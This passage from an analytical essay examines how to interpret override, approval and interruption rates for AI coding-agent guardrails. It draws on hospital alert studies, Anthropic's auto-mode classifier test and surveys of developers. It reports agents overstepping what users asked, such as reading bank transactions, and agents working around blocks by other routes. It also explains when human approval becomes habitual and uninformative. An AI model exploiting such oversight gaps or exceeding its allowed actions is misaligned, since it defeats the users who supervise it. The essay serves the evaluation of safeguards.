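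Early warnings may also be more relevant. When Google surveyed developers about one set of problems, those who encountered them while compiling considered 74% to be real, compared with 21% for those who received a fix for code already in the repository. Sadowski and colleagues explain that testing and review have usually caught the serious errors by the time code reaches the repository. A team that moved a rule earlier might therefore see fewer overrides both because the warning is easier to act on and because more of the problems the rule finds still matter.

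### Checks that separate the explanations

The most direct check is to have experts review a random sample of overrides. For guardrails C and D, 20 overrides from each would be enough, because reviewers would expect to find about 20 justified ones for C and four for D. Less extreme cases need larger samples.

The reviewers should have the information that was available at the time, but not the user's decision or the outcome. They may assume there was a good reason for the override if they know a senior engineer overrode the block, or decide the danger was obvious if they know the command destroyed a week's work. The sample should also include some accepted blocks, both to hide which ones users overrode and to find mistaken blocks that users accepted.

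Some of the hospital studies were not blind in this way. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, an override counted as appropriate if the doctor's stated reason met the researchers' criteria and fitted the relevant guidelines. Agreement between reviewers was high, from 0.79 to 0.97 out of a possible 1, but starting from the doctor's reason may make reviewers more inclined to accept it.

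Agreement was lower where reviewers worked from the patients' records. In Park and colleagues' study, it was 0.47 on whether a warning was relevant and 0.28 on whether the response to it was right. In McCoy's study, it was 0.46 on whether a warning was appropriate. Judging the response seems to be harder than judging the warning.

An easier check is to compare override rates across rules and users, using data the company already has. The table shows three invented patterns. Each cell gives the override rate for a deployment rule, followed by the rate for a deletion rule.

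| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 91%, 12% | 14%, 11% | 92%, 90% |
| Developer 2 | 88%, 9% | 93%, 89% | 88%, 91% |
| Developer 3 | 90%, 14% | 12%, 13% | 90%, 87% |

In pattern 1, everyone overrides the deployment rule and hardly anyone overrides the deletion rule, so the team should look at the deployment rule. In pattern 2, one developer overrides nearly everything. That person may be careless or may have a job that the rules don't suit, so it is most useful to compare people who do similar work.

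In pattern 3, all users override all types of warning at high rates. Ray and colleagues argue that similar override rates across types suggest fatigue, since people seem to have stopped distinguishing between warnings. But rates would also be high for every type if all the rules were bad, as most of them seem to have been in Park and colleagues' sample. Distinguishing fatigue from bad rules requires reviewing the individual cases.

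Pattern 1 can mislead too, as Google's placeholder check shows, because everyone may misunderstand the same warning. Ray and colleagues discuss a hospital study in which drug interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. They suggest that doctors may have underestimated those warnings in particular, perhaps because of how the software presented them. In that case, making the severity clearer would probably help more than narrowing the rule, which could make the software miss dangerous combinations.

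A team can test whether a poor explanation contributes to overrides by keeping the rule the same and showing the old text to a random half of users and clearer text to the rest. If the clearer text leads to fewer overrides, the explanation was part of the problem. The team would still need to review some cases, because more persuasive wording can also get people to accept mistaken blocks.

If users were right to override a rule, little harm should follow. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite a study in which drugs harmed patients after 9.4% of the overrides that experts judged inappropriate and 4.3% of those they judged appropriate. The difference supports the experts' judgments, but hindsight could explain some of it if the experts knew which patients had come to harm.

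Outcomes are much weaker evidence than expert review. If those two percentages applied to guardrails C and D, harm would follow about 40 of C's 900 overrides and 75 of D's, or 4.4% and 8.3%. Telling these rates apart reliably would take about 600 overrides from each guardrail, compared with the 20 or so that experts would need to review. A single bad outcome is even weaker evidence, because some patients are harmed after a reasonable override. A user may also override the block on a dangerous command that happens to do no damage.

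Many systems ask users to explain an override. Doctors' most common reasons for overriding drug warnings include that they will monitor the patient and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. These reasons can help explain why a warning is overridden so often. If many doctors report that their patient tolerated the same combination last year, the software could check for that before it warns them.

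People choose override reasons in a hurry, often from a menu, and the quickest option may not be the true one. Several studies in Poly and colleagues' review list "other" as a common choice, with no explanation. Villa Zapata and colleagues are also concerned about the reason "will monitor", because most studies report little or nothing about whether patients were later harmed.

In McCoy's data, doctors' menu choices did not always match what happened to the orders. In their last response to the warning, doctors marked the dose as correct for 168 of the 487 orders. But only 99 orders went unchanged, so doctors must have changed or stopped at least 69 of those 168 at some point. Perhaps they had already adjusted the dose when they chose that option, or the patient's condition changed later. An analyst with only the menu choices would have counted all 168 as rejections of the warning.

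Reasons for an override are more useful when someone can verify them. If a doctor overrides a warning and promises to monitor the patient, the hospital can check whether the doctor ordered a blood test. If a developer overrides a block on a deletion because "there is a backup", a script can check whether the backup exists. Nobody can check a reason such as "I know what I'm doing".

### Where AI guardrails differ from hospital warnings

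The reasons for judging the warning and the response separately apply to any guardrail that people can override. But the percentages don't carry over, and several differences affect how to interpret an override rate.

Unlike a doctor who overrides a warning about their own decision, a developer who releases an agent's blocked command is defending the agent's decision, and may not have read the command closely. Trębacz and colleagues worry that users approve commands they don't fully understand, which is a reason to give the developer's override less weight as evidence against the rule. But developers usually know what they asked for, which is often the information the guardrail lacks.

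The strength of an override reason also depends on how quickly the harm would happen. "Will monitor" can be a good reason to override a warning that a drug might slowly affect the kidneys, because the doctor can stop the drug if a test result worsens, but it is a poor reason to run a command that will erase a disk in two seconds.

An agent can also handle many blocks before a person sees them, as in OpenAI's snapshot. Suppose a guardrail makes 100 blocks, 80 of them mistaken. The agent finds another acceptable route after 70 of the mistaken blocks and five of the correct ones, which leaves 25 for the user. If the user correctly overrides the ten mistaken blocks and upholds the other 15, the override rate is 40%, even though 80% of the original blocks were mistaken. A very poor rule could therefore have a moderate override rate because the agent works around most of its mistakes.

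A team can often find out what an overridden command would destroy by running it in a disposable copy of the project, as Wu and colleagues' guardrail does before approving commands. This is an advantage over hospitals, which can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it to compare the results. The method works well for deleted files and changed settings, but less well for an email or a live deployment, because the copy doesn't include the people who would read the email or the customers using the service.

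## What approval rates show when people approve by habit

A permission prompt in Claude Code's manual mode, unlike a block, does not indicate danger, and users nearly always approve it. In its article about building auto mode, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. In its August 2026 announcement, it reported 97%. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

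Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts reflexively, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Both may well be true, but the approval rate can't show how much each contributes.

### What 97% is compatible with

Suppose two developers each get 1,000 prompts, ten of them for dangerous actions. The first reads every command and rejects all ten, along with 20 harmless actions she didn't want. The second never reads the commands, but rejects 30 actions because he has thought of something else for the agent to do. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the second probably approves all ten dangerous actions.

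The approval rate limits how many dangerous actions people can have stopped. If they rejected 3% of prompts and 6% of the actions were dangerous, at least half of the dangerous actions went ahead. If only 0.1% were dangerous, the same rate would be possible whether people stopped all, some or none of them.

An average approval rate can also obscure large differences between users. If nine in ten prompts go to people who approve everything and the rest go to people who reject 30% of theirs, the average approval rate is 97%.

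The share of prompts that users rejected fell from 7% to 3% between Anthropic's two figures. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, or the users who rejected the most may have moved to auto mode. Allow rules also change the rate. If a developer rejects 30 of 1,000 prompts and then writes rules that automatically allow 800 of the routine commands, she will reject 30 of the remaining 200. Her approval rate drops from 97% to 85%, although she is no more careful than before.

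Users rejected 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything, but this doesn't necessarily mean they pay closer attention to plans. A plan contains many decisions, and a user can reject it over any one of them. If each plan had 16 decisions, each with an independent 3% chance of an objection, users would reject about 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes.

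Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that the 93% approval rate shows that approving each action doesn't match how people work with agents, not that users are irresponsible. That seems a fair description of the problem, but the approval rate can't establish it unless we also know which actions people should have rejected.

### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

A seeded test inserts a case with a known right answer into ordinary work. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage.

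The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of them stopped the command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

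The tester and the classifier made different decisions in 806 cases, and the classifier was right in 800 of them. If they had been equally accurate, each would have been right in about half of those cases, so chance can't explain the result.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. They stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier stopped alone. Perhaps the commands that the classifier allowed also looked less alarming to people.

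Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used, so the classifier's 89% may depend on far fewer than 1,053 separate cases. For example, it would have scored about 89% if the vendor had shown nine commands equally often and the classifier had always blocked eight and allowed one. The testers' figure is more reliable in this respect because 1,053 different people made the decision, though other commands might have produced a different figure.

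### From 17% to 5% over a session

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate didn't change with session length.

This is better evidence of fatigue than a rising approval rate would be, because all of these approvals were mistakes. But each tester got only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between people who got it early and other people who got it late. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the command's position was chosen at random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

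The decline also explains only a small part of the approvals. If all testers had stopped the command at the same rate as those who got it early, about 179 would have stopped it instead of 143, and about 874 would still have approved it.

Software practitioners who use agents described a similar change in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. According to the study, repeated approval may therefore reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

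### How far the result applies

Anthropic commissioned the experiment and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Willison, who has no such interest, finds it easy to believe that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he notes that the classifier let through 11% of the commands.

The testers may have been less careful than developers usually are, because they weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. The command was also unmistakably dangerous, while real dangers are often harder to spot. It isn't clear which of these effects is largest, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers stop dangerous actions in their own projects.

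The classifier's test also seems to have been easy, since its recall was lower on Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions (83%) and on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests (19%).

More importantly, the published results include no false positive rate for either the classifier or the testers. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. If the testers also rejected 13.6% of the harmless prompts, they couldn't tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they rejected 3% of harmless prompts, as Claude Code's users do, they were about four and a half times as likely to reject the dangerous one as a harmless one. Auto mode's published false positive rate of 0.4% comes from other data, so it doesn't supply the missing rate.

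Some independent evidence suggests that developers working on real projects approve actions without much review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked about seven types of action, 64% said they often approved at least one without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

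Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. The share was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). The figures are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, but developers have no obvious reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

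### When people stopped most of the overreach

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both kinds of error. People without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven, such as reading recent bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for.

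In one group, 34 people approved or denied every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, for a false positive rate of about 6%. Their overall approval rate was 73% because many of the actions were overreach. If only 1% had been overreach, the same error rates would have given an approval rate of about 94%, close to Anthropic's first figure. So people can approve 94% of prompts and still block most overreach, although they would probably become less alert if overreach were that rare.

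This task may have been easier than the one in Anthropic's experiment because the 34 participants had nothing else to do, answered only 18 prompts, and read a plain-language description of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Thirty of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a mild case of overreach that accounted for nearly a third of all mistaken approvals. Excluding that action, participants blocked 68% of the overreach.

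Another 44 people received only ten prompts each, because a model had approved the other eight actions. The model sent all seven overreach actions to the user, but participants still approved 46% of them, slightly more than the group that had to answer every prompt. A company that measured only what the model flagged would report a recall of 100%, but the model and the users together stopped 54% of the overreach actions. Participants in every group said they felt in control, so asking users about this can't replace a seeded test.

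The plain descriptions may be important, because prompts in real products often give much less information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, concludes that most show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and identified user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 31 of those, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the script. A user who reads that prompt carefully learns little more than one who approves it without looking, so habit isn't the only reason an approval can be uninformative.

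### When people leave the guarded mode

A low override rate can suggest that users agree with a guardrail when they have no good way to register disagreement. Users can't override auto mode's hard rules, such as the one against sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so the permission log will contain no overrides of these rules, even if most of the blocks they cause are mistakes.

Overriding a block can also take more effort than it is worth. For example, Codex's `/approve` command only gets the action a second review. Some users will give up on the action, and others will switch off the guardrail.

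The override rate can then improve because the most dissatisfied users have left. Suppose 100 developers each get ten blocks a week. Seventy-five of them override two and the other 25 override eight, so the override rate is 350 out of 1,000, or 35%. If the 25 then turn the guardrail off, the rate falls to 150 out of 750, or 20%, even though the guardrail is no better and a quarter of the developers now work without it.

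Anthropic's data suggest that bypassing permission prompts is common. Anthropic reported in its August announcement that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions. These sessions begin without ordinary prompts, so the 97% approval rate mostly describes the other sessions. Anthropic also reported that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or silenced a shell prompt. This figure is harder to interpret because it counts someone who silenced the prompt for one harmless command the same as someone who bypasses every check, and it doesn't show how recently or how often they did so.

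The reports about users' files contain more direct signs of harm. In 80 of the 105 cases that involved user review, the action was approved automatically. Some of these users had turned on a mode that allows everything to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The 80 cases don't show that automatic approval is more dangerous than clicking "yes", because nobody knows how many sessions of each kind went well.

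Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI has seen the same behaviour in Codex, where frustrated users switch to Full Access. That mode removes the sandbox's limits, so the only remaining restraint is the model's training. They don't report how many people use it.

### Interruption instead of approval

People who stop approving individual actions may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users' habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

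Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking each action in advance and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. If that is right, the approval rate is a poor measure of oversight. A developer who lets 200 actions run and stops the agent twice may have supervised it well, but the permission log shows 200 approvals.

The news site The Decoder gave the increase less weight, writing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The intervention rate rose by four percentage points, which nearly doubled it, so the increase can fairly be described as either small or large.

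A more serious difficulty is that the two trends may come from different sessions. If 40% of experienced users' turns were in automatically approved sessions that nobody interrupted, and users interrupted 15% of the other turns, the average would still be 9%. In that case, nobody would be actively monitoring the agent in the sessions where it had the most freedom. The people with 750 sessions are also unusual. The data on automatic approval cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study averaged about five a day, and may have worked differently from the beginning. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input.

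People also usually interrupt agents for reasons other than danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. While 65% said they intervened when the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason.

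Like a block rate, an interruption rate can fall for good or bad reasons. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The staff probably intervened less because the agent needed less help, but without the success rate, the same fall could have looked like declining oversight.

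Baumann and colleagues independently found that users interrupted about 4.5% of turns in the Claude Code sessions they studied, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. After about 46% of prompts, users objected once the agent had finished, with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. A measure that counts only approvals and interruptions would therefore miss most of the occasions when users disagreed with the agent.

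Objecting afterwards works well for code that the user can change, but it is too late for a sent email or a deleted database. Interruption can also come too late. The median turn in Baumann and colleagues' data lasted about 20 seconds, so a person has to be watching at the right moment to stop a harmful command before it finishes. A permission prompt holds the action until the person answers.

Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic makes the agent, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer prompts, but its experiment with the testers supports the argument when people face long runs of routine approvals. The experiment is weaker support when people face only a few important decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.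 A developer who gets one such prompt a week, about their own database, is probably less likely to approve it by habit than a tester on the fiftieth prompt of a session.
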